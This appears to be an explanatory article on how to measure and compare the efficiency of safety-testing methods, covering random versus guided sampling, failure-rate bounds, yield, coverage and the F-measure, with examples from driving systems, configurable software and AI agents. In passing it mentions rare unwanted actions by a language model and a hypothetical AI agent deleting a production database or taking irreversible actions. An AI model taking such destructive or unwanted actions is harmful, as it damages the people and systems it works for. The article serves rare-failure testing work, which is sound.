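# Measuring and comparing how efficiently safety tests find failures

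## Searching for failures by sampling

Much of the safety testing of software, vehicles and AI models works by sampling. A tester picks a case, runs it on the system under test (the program, vehicle controller or AI model) and judges the outcome as pass or fail. Each case run and judged is a sample, and a sample is a failure if the system does something it must not do. The simplest method, random testing, draws cases as ordinary use would produce them and counts the failures. Many other methods choose cases to find failures sooner, and the people who publish them usually report the gain as a multiple, such as ten times or three thousand times fewer samples than random testing. That multiple is an efficiency ratio, which is one method's result divided by the result of a baseline, nearly always random testing. Its size depends on what the tester counts, how many samples each method may use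 (the budget) and how many times the experiment was repeated.

In an invented example, the developer of a driving system has a pool of 10,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The system fails on 200 of them, and each scenario gives the same result every time it is run. The developer doesn't know which scenarios fail or how many. If every scenario in the pool is equally likely to occur in ordinary use, the failure rate p, the probability that a randomly drawn sample fails, is 2%.

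### Waiting for a first failure

How many random samples does the developer need before the first failure? Call the expected number E. The first sample always costs 1. With probability p it fails and the wait is over. With probability 1 − p it passes, and the developer is back at the start with E samples still to go on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. For the pool that is 50 samples. (Setting each scenario aside after use, instead of returning it to the pool, lowers the figure to 49.8. The distinction starts to matter only when a tester has used up a good part of the pool.)

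The number of samples needed to find a first failure varies widely around the average. The chance of seeing no failure in n samples is (1 − p)^n, because all n must pass. After 50 samples from the pool, that chance is still 36%. Half of all testers would find a failure by the 35th sample, but one in twenty would still have found none after 148.

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 the same formulas give an expected wait of 100,000 samples:

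| Random samples drawn | Chance of no failure, p = 2% | Chance of no failure, p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 99.95% |
| 150 | 5% | 99.85% |
| 2,000 | practically 0 | 98% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 37% |
| 300,000 | practically 0 | 5% |

Real systems can fail this rarely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, and their typical finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester sampling episodes at random would need over 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the training had used. Testers usually run far fewer episodes for evaluation than for training, so most would have concluded that the agent did not fall.

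A rate like that might not matter for a product with few users, but OpenAI says it has more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). If each of them sent a single request, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 10,000 failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in deployment. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) are concerned about even rarer, one-in-a-billion events, such as an AI agent deleting a production database. Some rates that developers already publish are low enough to make random sampling slow. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 took certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, so finding one instance at random would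 take more than 10,000 completions on average.

### What a clean record shows

If a tester draws n random samples and none fails, the failure rate p might be zero or merely low, and the formula above limits how high it can plausibly be. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is 5%, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. At any higher rate, that chance would be below 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

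Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, give the exact upper bound on a side effect's rate when no patient in a drug trial suffers it. The bound is 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of patients and α is the accepted chance of error (0.05 for a 95% bound). They also use it to choose how many patients a study needs. For example, seven patients without hearing loss are enough to show with 90% confidence that a treatment causes hearing loss in fewer than 31% of patients. They warn against calling a treatment harmless because no harm occurred in a small trial.

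If the driving developer saw no failures in 150 samples, they could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would need 300,000 samples without a failure. That is three times the average number of samples it takes to find a first failure at that rate, because stopping at the average would give less than 95% confidence.

People who evaluate language models often run into this problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 model outputs. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with any rate up to about 1 in 930. The paper's running example is Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Reichherzer and colleagues trained further to write a secure comparison of two secret tokens.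 A sample of 2,000 outputs from either the original or the retrained model usually contains no insecure comparison. Both models therefore get the same upper bound, 0.15%, and nobody can tell whether the retraining helped. Reichherzer and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand outputs in total to show that it had.

The best-known use of the rule is for self-driving cars, with each mile counted as a sample. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an engineering.com article, reports their answer as 275 million miles without a failure, which is 3 divided by the rate. RAND points out that Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. Even this low rate amounts to some 33,000 deaths over that distance.

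Waymo's fleet has now almost covered this distance. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a tucson.com article, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him or her and drove off. It's debatable whether this was a failure of the Waymo system, but the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of blame. If this death is counted the same way, the 3/n bound no longer applies. With exactly one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the demonstration would take about 435 million miles. According to a 2026 French report, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

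The bound is an upper limit on how often a system fails in the kind of use the samples represent. It can't show that no failure exists, and it holds only if the tester drew the cases independently and the check for failure catches the failures that occur.

### Choosing the next case

Guided methods try to find failures sooner by using information about where they are likely. Some of that information can come from samples already drawn, including passes, which usually differ in how close they came to failure. If the car cleared a pedestrian by three metres in one scenario and by twenty centimetres in another, scenarios resembling the second are more likely to produce a failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, describe the usual way to use this information, which is to define a cost function, such as the smallest distance between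 the car and any other vehicle, and search for cases that reduce it. The search has found a failure when the function drops below a safety threshold. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do something similar within a single model's outputs. At intervals, they shift the sampling budget towards the partly written outputs that look most likely to end in the rare event.

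This approach can't start when the only signal is pass or fail, because it has nothing to learn from until a failure turns up. Uesato and colleagues got around this by learning from earlier versions of their agents, saved during training, which failed far more often than the finished ones. They used those failures to train a predictor that takes little compute to run and estimates which starting conditions lead to failure. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

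If the finished agent's failures have nothing in common with those of its predecessors, the predictor in such a method selects the wrong cases. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which replays the cases that caused failures in training. On the humanoid, it needed a median of 10,000 episodes, against 110,000 for random testing. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all its old failures, so the team had to fall back on random testing after replaying them all. The replay method needed 220,000 episodes in its worst result, against 180,000 in random testing's worst.

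When a guided method finds no failures, the 3/n bound does not apply, because the method doesn't draw its cases as ordinary use would. A thousand samples with no failures, taken from the part of the pool that a predictor flagged as dangerous, may be strong evidence that the system is safe, or may only show that the predictor was bad. In a blog post about these search algorithms, Stanford AI Lab says that more work is needed on how sure one can be of a system's safety after a search finds no failures.

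### Any failure, many failures, or a rate

The most modest goal of a search is to find any failure at all, which Corso and colleagues call falsification. A single counterexample proves that the system can fail and gives an engineer something to debug.

A developer who wants to repair the system needs many different failures. A failure is distinct from a fault, the underlying defect that causes it. If the driving system misjudges distances in heavy rain, every rainy scenario with a stopped car ahead may fail, and that one fault could account for dozens of the 200 failures in the pool. A method that keeps returning to rainy scenarios finds failures quickly, but the developer learns very little after the first few. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as counting species. A test input corresponds to an individual animal, and the behaviour it triggers (such as a crash at a particular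 place in the program) corresponds to its species. Some species are abundant and others very rare, so a biologist can catch a thousand animals of one species and still miss many others.

The third goal is to estimate how often the system fails, which is the goal that matters for deciding whether to release it. Even a long list of failures is not enough to estimate this rate. Yang and colleagues note that finding an input on which a language model misbehaves does not establish how often the failure occurs. To estimate the rate from a guided search, the tester has to correct for the search's focus on dangerous cases, usually by importance sampling, which gives less weight to cases that the search drew too often.

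How much a method improves on random testing can depend on whether the goal is to find one failure or to estimate the failure rate. Using the same predictor for both, Uesato and colleagues found a first failure with 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in a driving simulator, and 3,100 times fewer on the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 14 and 34 times fewer episodes, respectively. Their explanation is that a search can stop at one failure of any kind, while an estimate has to cover every kind.

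### Samples and runs

A run is one complete execution of a testing method from its starting state, and it may contain thousands of samples. The distinction between runs and samples hardly matters for random testing, because each sample is drawn independently. This means 10,000 random samples provide 10,000 independent pieces of evidence about the failure rate, and a tester can split one long run after each failure and treat the segments as many short runs.

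In a guided run, the samples depend on one another. Böhme notes that in search-based software testing, the species that future inputs discover depend on how well past inputs scored. Early luck therefore affects the whole run. Suppose a method settles on one region of the 10,000 scenarios after its first few results and spends the rest of a 400-sample budget there. Half the time, a quarter of the scenarios in that region fail, and the method finds about 100 failures. The other half of the time, the region contains no failures, and the method finds none. A developer who sees only one good run and treats its 400 samples as independent will report that 25% of samples fail, give or take four percentage points. The true average over runs is 12.5%, but each run gives a rate near either 25% or zero. A second run might reveal the problem, but raising the budget to 10,000 samples wouldn't if the method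 never leaves its region.

Ten thousand samples from one guided run are a single observation of the method. Measuring how well the method performs requires restarting it from scratch with fresh randomness and looking at the spread of the results. Uesato and colleagues repeated their evaluation many times and counted how often the estimate was off by more than a factor of three. Yang and colleagues report the error that 95% of repeated runs stay within. They say the computation this required limited the size of the models they could study, the larger of which has about 2.6 billion parameters. Significance tests address how many runs are needed before a difference between two methods is meaningful.

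The right measure of efficiency depends on the goal, and the ratio between two methods tested on the same pool of scenarios can be quite different under different measures. The most common measure is the yield, the number of failures divided by the number of samples used. A tester who needs only one failure will care more about how many samples it takes to find it. Methods meant to estimate the failure rate should be compared by how many samples they need to reach a given precision. For a developer who needs to make repairs, the relevant measure is how many different failures a method finds within its budget.

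## Judging a method by failures per sample

If the driving developer picks 500 of the 10,000 scenarios with a guided method and the system fails 100 of those 500, the yield (failures divided by samples) is 20%. Random testing would have a yield of about 2%, so the efficiency ratio is 10. Many papers call yield the "failure rate", which is easy to confuse with p, the rate at which the system fails in ordinary use. A good search can have a yield of 90% even when p is close to zero.

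Yield is attractive because anyone can calculate it by counting, without a theory of why the system fails or an estimate of how many failures are left. When samples are expensive, it also indicates how much each failure costs to find. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, van Deursen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing test tasks for AI agents. Running one agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, cost $225, or 45 cents a task. One family of methods uses a separate language model to estimate how hard each task is, then runs the agent on the hardest fifth. In the best result on this benchmark, 53.0% of the selected tasks exposed a failure, against 27.4% of randomly chosen ones. At 45 cents a task, that is about 85 cents per failure instead of $1.64. The true saving is probably smaller, because hard tasks tend to take an agent longer and yield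 reflects cost exactly only when all samples cost the same.

The inverse of yield is samples per failure, which is five at a yield of 20% and fifty at 2%. Some testers prefer samples per fault, which counts each underlying defect once, no matter how many failures it causes.

### Failures and faults in JHipster

Usually nobody knows how many failures a method missed. One exception is JHipster, a program that generates web applications from a list of options, such as the database, the build tool and the login method. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, built every valid combination of its options, 26,256 in all, on 80 machines over four nights. Of these, 9,376 (35.7%) failed. The team traced 99% of the failures to six faults. One fault, which appears when the MariaDB database is combined with the Gradle build tool, accounted for 37% of the failing configurations.

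Halin and colleagues had the result for every configuration, so they could work out what different selection methods would have found. They calculated yield, which they call failure efficiency, and fault efficiency, the number of different faults found divided by the number of samples. Pairwise sampling picks a small set of configurations in which every pair of option settings appears at least once, and four-wise sampling does the same for every group of four. Dissimilarity sampling looks for configurations that differ from one another as much as possible. "All-most-enabled-disabled" tests every configuration that has as many options as possible switched on, or as many as possible switched off.

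| Method | Samples | Failures found | Yield | Faults found (of 6) | Fault efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41 | 14.6 | 35.7% | 4.5 | 11.0% |
| Pairwise | 41 | 14 | 34.1% | 5 | 12.2% |
| Dissimilarity | 41 | 17.6 | 43.0% | 4.7 | 11.5% |
| Random | 374 | 133.6 | 35.7% | 5.6 | 1.5% |
| Four-wise | 374 | 161 | 43.0% | 6 | 1.6% |
| Dissimilarity | 374 | 139.2 | 37.2% | 4.6 | 1.2% |
| All-most-enabled-disabled | 574 | 190 | 33.1% | 2 | 0.35% |

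Random testing found failures in more than a third of samples, which limited how much any other method could improve on it. The best yield in the study was 43%, or 1.2 times the random yield. Even a method that found a failure in every sample would have reached only 2.8 times the random yield.

Halin and colleagues found no correlation between failure efficiency and fault efficiency. With 41 samples, pairwise sampling found fewer failures than random testing but more faults. With 374 samples, dissimilarity sampling found more failures than random testing but, on average, one fewer fault. All-most-enabled-disabled sampling found 190 failures from only two faults.

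Fault efficiency is only useful for comparing methods that use the same number of samples. There are six faults to find in the study, so a method that uses 374 samples can't score above 1.6%, and testing every configuration scores 0.02%. The highest score, 33.5%, came from a method that tests two configurations and finds 0.67 faults on average.

Two yields in the published table are too low by a factor of 100. "One-enabled" sampling, which switches on one option at a time, found 12.5 failures in 34 samples, which is a yield of 37%, but the table gives 0.37%. The yield of "one-disabled" sampling should be 23%, not 0.23%. Halin and colleagues conclude that both methods perform very poorly. That is fair when the methods are judged by faults, but one-enabled sampling has a slightly higher yield than random sampling.

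The averages also don't show how much the results varied by chance. Over 100 repetitions with 374 samples, the number of failures that dissimilarity sampling found had a standard deviation of 32, compared with 8 for random testing. A single repetition could easily have made dissimilarity sampling look 20% worse than random testing, or 28% better.

Random testing in this study gives every configuration an equal chance of being picked, but people use some JHipster configurations more than others. JHipster's developers had been testing 12 configurations after every change, chosen to cover the most popular options, and none of them failed. Twelve configurations drawn at random would have included about four failures, with a 0.5% chance of including none. The 35.7% failure rate therefore doesn't measure the share of users who ran into a failure.

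### Samples per fault

*A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues, 2016) ranks methods by samples per fault. It uses 135 known faults from 24 C programs, including the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser. A method gets credit for a fault if it selects at least one configuration in which the fault occurs, so the comparison doesn't depend on the quality of any particular bug detector.

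Most-enabled-disabled ranked first. It tests at most two configurations of each file, one with every option on and one with every option off, and it found just under 80% of the faults with an average of 1.3 configurations per file. Six-wise sampling found all 135 faults but ranked last because it needed about 10 configurations per file. It used about six times as many samples per fault as most-enabled-disabled.

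That is an average over all the faults found, and the last faults take many more samples to find than the first. Going from most-enabled-disabled to six-wise sampling adds nearly nine configurations per file and finds about 28 more faults. Each of these extra faults takes about 25 times as many samples to find as those found by most-enabled-disabled. Medeiros and colleagues suggest small samples while the code is changing quickly and larger ones before a release.

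The ranking also depended on some simplifications. In the main comparison, Medeiros and colleagues ignored both the rules about which options may be combined and any options that reach a file through header files (definitions shared by many files). They then repeated the comparison without each simplification in turn, using 47 faults from the Linux kernel and BusyBox, a set of system tools. Including header files added 238 options to the average Linux file, which otherwise had 3, and random testing rose from seventh place to second. When the team enforced the rules about combinations, pairwise sampling fell from second place to fifth, and they couldn't compute the larger samples, from three-wise up.

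Most-enabled-disabled stayed in first or second place in the efficiency rankings from 24 programs, but it did much worse on JHipster. Halin and colleagues found no faults there when they chose the two configurations the way Medeiros and colleagues had, by taking the first ones their software returned.

### A classifier that finds failures "about 3 times" more often

In a 2020 Stanford course project, *Adversarial Weakness Recognition for Efficient Black-Box Validation*, Moss tested a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. The network misread 677 of the 10,000 images in the pool, so random testing has a yield of 6.8%. Moss trained a second network, a failure classifier, to predict which images the first would misread. The classifier flagged 627 images, of which 153 were failures, a yield of 24.4%. Moss describes this as about 3 times better than random, though the ratio is closer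 to 3.6.

Moss worked in 10 rounds of 500 randomly drawn images each. In each round, Moss ran the system under test on half of the images to get training examples, and the classifier then picked likely failures from the other half. Each round continued training the classifier from the previous round, so the 10 rounds were not independent runs. Within the rounds, the classifier's picks had an average yield of 23.7%, give or take 11 percentage points, against 6.2% for random picks.

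Moss doesn't give the ratio for each round, so we can't see directly how it changed as samples accumulated. The only figure it gives for every round is the AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen pass (0.5 for guessing). The AUC rose from 0.608 in the first round to 0.705 in the last, so the ratio was probably lower at the start than at the end. But with only about 20 picks per round, the ratios for individual rounds would have been very noisy.

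The ratio also leaves out the samples that trained the classifier. In a typical round, Moss ran the system on 250 random images, about 17 of which failed, and then on about 23 images the classifier picked, five or six of which failed. About 8% of all these images failed, or 1.2 times the random rate. This ratio would be higher for a developer who trained the classifier once and then used it on a much larger pool.

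### The ratio falls as the pool runs out

Suppose the driving developer keeps using the guided method after the first 500 scenarios. It finds 160 failures in 2,000 samples, and all 200 after testing the whole pool.

| Samples | Guided method finds | Random testing finds | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 160 | 40 | 4 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 |

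All three ratios are correct, and they describe the same method on the same pool. The decline is unavoidable. If the pool has N samples, F of which are failures, and the guided method finds G failures in n samples, random testing would find nF/N on average. The ratio is therefore G ÷ (nF/N), which equals (G/F) ÷ (n/N), the share of the failures found divided by the share of the pool tested. When the developer has tested the whole pool, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1 for any method.

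The same formula gives the highest possible ratio. The ratio can't exceed N/n, because a method can't find more than F failures. It also can't exceed N/F, which is 1/p, or 50 for this pool, because a method can't find more failures than it has samples. As the guided method goes from 500 to 2,000 samples, its ratio drops from 10 to 4, even though it rises from half of the highest possible ratio to 80% of it.

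The 1/p limit makes it risky to compare ratios between systems. On SWE-bench Verified, the best selection by Asgari and colleagues had 1.9 times the yield of random testing. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, one agent failed about 64.5% of the tasks, so no method could have had more than 1.55 times the yield of random testing. The selection for that agent came close to that limit, with a ratio of 1.4 and failures in 91.7% of the tasks it chose.

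Other fields that search large pools have run into the same limits. *Matbench Discovery* (2023), a benchmark for finding stable crystals, divides a model's yield by that of random selection and also reports the maximum possible ratio, about 6.5. Chemists who screen compounds for possible drugs call this ratio an enrichment factor and specify how much of the library it covers. *TopU-LBVS* (2026), a screening benchmark, reports it at 1% and 10%, and warns that the 1% figure is coarse in small libraries because it is based on few compounds. *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* (2024) proposes a replacement for the enrichment factor, partly because the factor's maximum depends on the share of active compounds in the test set.

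Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, show the decline using data from real tests. They recorded 824 trials of an AI agent handling airline bookings in 70 scenarios, then replayed the records in 30 random orders to see what different testing policies would have found. They weighted each failure by its consequences, from 1 for a failed look-up to 5 for an irreversible action. With 50 trials, their guided policy scored 3.5 times as much as uniform testing, which gives every scenario an equal turn. The ratio fell to 3.0 at 100 trials, 2.4 at 300 and 1.2 at 700. Over the same range, the guided policy's score rose from 86% to 99.7% of the best possible score.

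Even at a fixed budget of 50 trials, the ratio depends on what the tester counts. The reported costs imply that the guided policy found about 44 failures and uniform testing about 22, so without the weights the ratio is 2.0 instead of 3.5. The guided trials also happened to be cheaper. Per dollar, the ratio is 5.0 with the weights and 2.9 without them. (The costs cover only the simulated customer, not the agent.)

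### Sampling without a limit

A method that generates new cases doesn't use up a fixed pool. Suppose each random test has a 2% chance of finding a failure, each test from a guided generator has a 20% chance, and neither rate changes. As samples accumulate, the yields approach 2% and 20%, so their ratio settles at 10. More samples only make the measured ratio more precise. After 500 samples from each method, its typical error is about a third, mostly because random testing has found only about 10 failures. After 10,000 samples from each, the typical error is about 7%.

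When failures are rare, the ratio can settle at a very large value. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) tested the controller of a simulated lunar lander by adding noise to its sensor readings. With ordinary noise, the lander missed its pad about once in 1.8 million landings. The team trained a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, to produce noise that makes the lander miss. Of 1,000 samples from the trained model, 66.7% were failures, so the ratio is about 1.2 million.

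A tester would approach that figure only after a great many samples, because training had a budget of 100,000 simulations. Someone who trained the model and then drew 1,000 samples would have about 670 failures from 101,000 simulations. The ratio would then be about 12,000, not counting any failures found during training. Here the ratio rises with every further sample, because the training simulations are spread over more samples.

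### Yield block by block

Many methods keep learning while they test, so their chance of finding a failure changes during the run. In *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss (2021) tested software that predicts an aircraft's flight path, part of a commercial system still in development. Moss used adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to steer a simulation towards likely failures. It found 4,394 failures in 5,000 simulated flights, while random testing found 5 in the same number. The yields are 88% and 0.1%, a ratio of almost 880.

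For about the first 500 flights, though, the two methods performed similarly. The guided search began to exploit what it had found only after that. If it found only a handful of failures in those 500 flights, its yield over the other 4,500 was about 98%, so the overall figure of 88% doesn't describe either part of the run. If Moss had stopped at 500 flights, the ratio would probably have been unremarkable, and a longer run would have raised it slightly more.

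The remedy is to report the yield for each block of samples separately: the failures found between sample 501 and sample 1,000, for instance, divided by 500. The figures that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury give for their airline agent make it possible to do this for their guided policy:

| Trials | Guided score per trial | Uniform score per trial | Ratio within the block | Ratio since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
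| 1–50 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 51–100 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 101–300 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 301–700 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

After 700 trials the guided policy was still ahead overall, but in the last 400 it found less than a third as many failures as uniform testing did. It had nearly used up the recorded trials that end in failure, so it had to run more and more of its trials on the 24 scenarios that never fail. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury suggest treating this turning point as a sign that the pool has no failures left.

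In the driving example, the guided method's yield is 20% over the first 500 scenarios, 4% over the next 1,500 and 0.5% over the remaining 8,000. A developer who checks after 2,000 samples sees a cumulative yield of 8%, four times the yield of random sampling, and may well continue. The next 8,000 samples will find only 40 more failures. If the developer has a second, untested pool of the same kind, 8,000 random samples from it would find about 160.

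A method can be worth continuing even when its block yield is low. After the first 500 samples, 100 failures remain among 9,500 scenarios, so testing the rest at random would yield about 1%. The guided method's 4% yield over the next 1,500 samples is nearly four times as good. The baseline for deciding whether to continue is what another method would find from that point on.

Blocks have to be large enough to contain a fair number of failures. In a block of 50 samples with a true yield of 2%, the tester expects one failure, and a result of zero or three could be due to chance.

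### Finding the same failure again and again

A method can get a very high yield by finding one failure and repeating it with small variations. Something like this happened in the flight-path search, where many failures occurred because the route contained the same waypoint twice in a row. Moss notes that some failures may differ only slightly. After fixing the handling of duplicate waypoints, an engineer may have little use for many of the 4,394 failures.

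This is a serious objection to using yield alone, and the usual answer is to report a measure of coverage as well, meaning how much of the full range of failures the method reached. Delecki and colleagues did this for the lunar lander, starting with 1,000 real failures collected by random testing. They counted a real failure as covered if the method under evaluation found at least one failure about as similar to it as its five nearest neighbours among the real failures. Coverage is the share of real failures that are covered. They also report density, which is high when a method's failures resemble the common kinds of real failure.

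On the lander, adaptive stress testing had a higher yield than the diffusion model (91.2% against 66.7%) but much lower coverage (3.1% against 87.6%). A developer using the diffusion model would find 245 fewer failures per 1,000 samples but would see most of the ways the lander can miss its pad.

An average can also hide large differences between runs. In a test of an F-16 autopilot, adaptive stress testing had an average yield of 41% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. We would expect a spread that wide if two of the runs had produced failures almost every time and the other three almost never.

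Measuring coverage against real failures takes a lot of computation. To collect the lunar lander's failures, Delecki and colleagues ran 2 billion simulations, which would take a single processor core 520 days. Nobody would do this just to test a system, since it amounts to the random search that guided methods are supposed to replace.

*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), a contest between tools for testing an AI assistant that answers questions about a car manual, used an easier substitute. The organisers pooled the failures that all the tools had found, grouped similar ones together and counted how many groups each tool had reached. The final score gave equal weight to yield, coverage and the number of different safety warnings that a tool got the assistant to leave out. The weakness is that no tool loses points for missing a kind of failure that none of them found.

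Another option is to limit the credit for repeats. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which looks for recurring weaknesses in language models, proposes a score that counts failures of each kind only up to a cap. With a cap of three, 60 failures from the driving system's trouble with heavy rain would score 3, while 20 failures spread evenly over ten faults would score 20. The tester still has to decide which failures belong together, and that decision can change the result as much as the choice of method.

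Testers can sometimes get both high yield and broad coverage. *FATE-VLA* (2026) compares ways of generating tests for AI models that control robots, using the median of 10 runs. One variant used too much of its budget on a single cluster of failures, and on some models it found less varied failures than a simpler baseline did. But the variant with the largest gains in yield also found failures involving the widest range of objects.

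## Judging a method by the samples needed to find a first failure

Yield counts every failure a method finds, but sometimes only the first one matters. If the driving developer has decided not to release a system that causes any collision in the pool, the first collision rules out release and the next 99 don't affect the decision. One failure is also enough to start a repair. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) point out in *Adaptive Random Testing* that testers normally stop when a sample fails and resume only after fixing the fault. They therefore proposed judging a method by its F-measure, the expected number of samples it needs to find its first failure, where lower is better.

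Random testing has an F-measure of 1/p, or 50 samples for the pool. No method can find a failure in fewer than one sample, so an efficiency ratio based on the F-measure can be at most 1/p, the same limit as for a ratio based on yield.

### The F-, P- and E-measures

When Chen and colleagues made their proposal, the two most popular measures both used a fixed number of samples, n. The P-measure is the probability that at least one sample fails, and the E-measure is the expected number that fail. For random testing, P = 1 − (1 − p)^n and E = np. The two are almost equal when p and n are both small, as *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) notes, because so few samples rarely include more than one failure. With 10 random samples from the pool, the P-measure is 0.18 and the E-measure is 0.20.

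Suppose again that a guided generator has a 20% chance of finding a failure with each sample, against 2% for random testing. The efficiency ratio then depends on the measure:

| Measure | Random testing | Guided generator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-measure | 50 samples | 5 samples | 10 |
| E-measure, 50 samples | 1 failure | 10 failures | 10 |
| P-measure, 1 sample | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| P-measure, 10 samples | 18% | 89% | 4.9 |
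| P-measure, 50 samples | 64% | practically 100% | 1.6 |
| P-measure, 500 samples | practically 100% | practically 100% | 1.0 |

The P-measure's ratio shrinks because a probability can't exceed 100%. The same generator that finds a first failure ten times sooner is only 1.6 times as likely to find a failure in 50 samples.

Chen and colleagues had an objection to each of the older measures. A higher E-measure doesn't imply more faults, since all the failures may come from one, and the P-measure treats a set of samples with one failure the same as a set with thirty. The P-measure does suit a tester who runs a fixed batch overnight and looks at the results in the morning. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, recommend it for automated testing systems of this kind, and the F-measure for testers who stop at the first failure. (Some papers turn the ratio upside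 down. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, divide a method's F-measure by that of random testing, so that a value below 1 is an improvement.)

If a method's chance of finding a failure stays the same throughout, its F-measure is the inverse of its yield, so comparing two methods by either measure gives the same ratio. The ratios differ when a method learns as it runs. Moss's search for failures in flight-path software had almost 880 times the yield of random testing over 5,000 flights, but it did no better than random testing for the first 500 or so. Random testing would need about 1,000 flights on average to find a failure, so the search probably found its first one at most a few times sooner.

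### How much the wait varies

Random testing finds its first failure at sample k if the first k − 1 samples pass and the next one fails. This has probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, so k follows a geometric distribution. Its mean is 1/p and its standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, so the two are nearly equal when p is small. For the pool, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 49.5. About 19 runs in 20 would find their first failure between the 2nd sample and the 183rd.

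With a spread this wide, comparing single runs is close to worthless. If two testers both sample the pool at random, about one time in six one of them will need at least ten times as many samples as the other. Someone who ran each of two methods once could therefore easily report a tenfold gain where none exists. Chen and colleagues ran 3,000 pairs of runs on every program they studied, after calculating that about 1,500 would be enough to estimate each average to within 5%.

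It's easy to misjudge these probabilities. Uesato and colleagues write in an appendix that after 2/p random samples, twice the average wait, the chance of having seen no failure is still more than 50%. The formula in the same passage gives 14%.

### The dispute over adaptive random testing

Chen and colleagues introduced the F-measure to evaluate their own method, adaptive random testing, which is meant to improve on random testing by spreading the test cases apart. Several groups of researchers had independently observed that inputs that cause failures tend to cluster, and the method relies on this. If failures cluster, then so do passes, and the neighbours of an input that has just passed are poor candidates for the next sample.

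Chen and colleagues describe a program that takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 10. The programmer has written the condition x + y > 3 instead of x + y > 4. The program fails whenever the sum lies between 3 and 4, so the failing inputs form a diagonal strip across the square of possible inputs. Suppose a tester tries (2.2, 2.2), which passes. Trying (2.1, 2.1) next would reveal little more about where the strip is, because the two points are so close together. To avoid this, their method draws ten random candidates before each sample, measures how far each is from the nearest input already tried, and runs the one with the largest distance.

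The method was tested on 12 short numerical programs with deliberately inserted faults and failure rates between 0.03% and 0.18%. On all 12, it needed fewer samples than random testing to find a first failure. The reduction was at least 34% on nine programs, but on two it was under 2% and within the margin of error. In the best case, the average fell from 1,431 samples to 686, an efficiency ratio of 2.1.

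Spreading the samples out, as adaptive random testing does, does little to remove luck from the result. The confidence intervals for one program, airy, imply that the standard deviation of the number of samples needed was about 70% of the mean with adaptive random testing, compared with 99% with random testing. In the worst case simulated by Chen, Kuo and Merkel in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure*, the spread was very similar to that of random testing.

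The F-measure also leaves out the work of choosing the samples. Choosing each sample requires calculating the distance from each of ten candidates to every earlier sample, so the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of samples. A run of 686 samples takes about 2.3 million distance calculations and saves about 745 samples, or roughly 3,000 calculations per sample saved.

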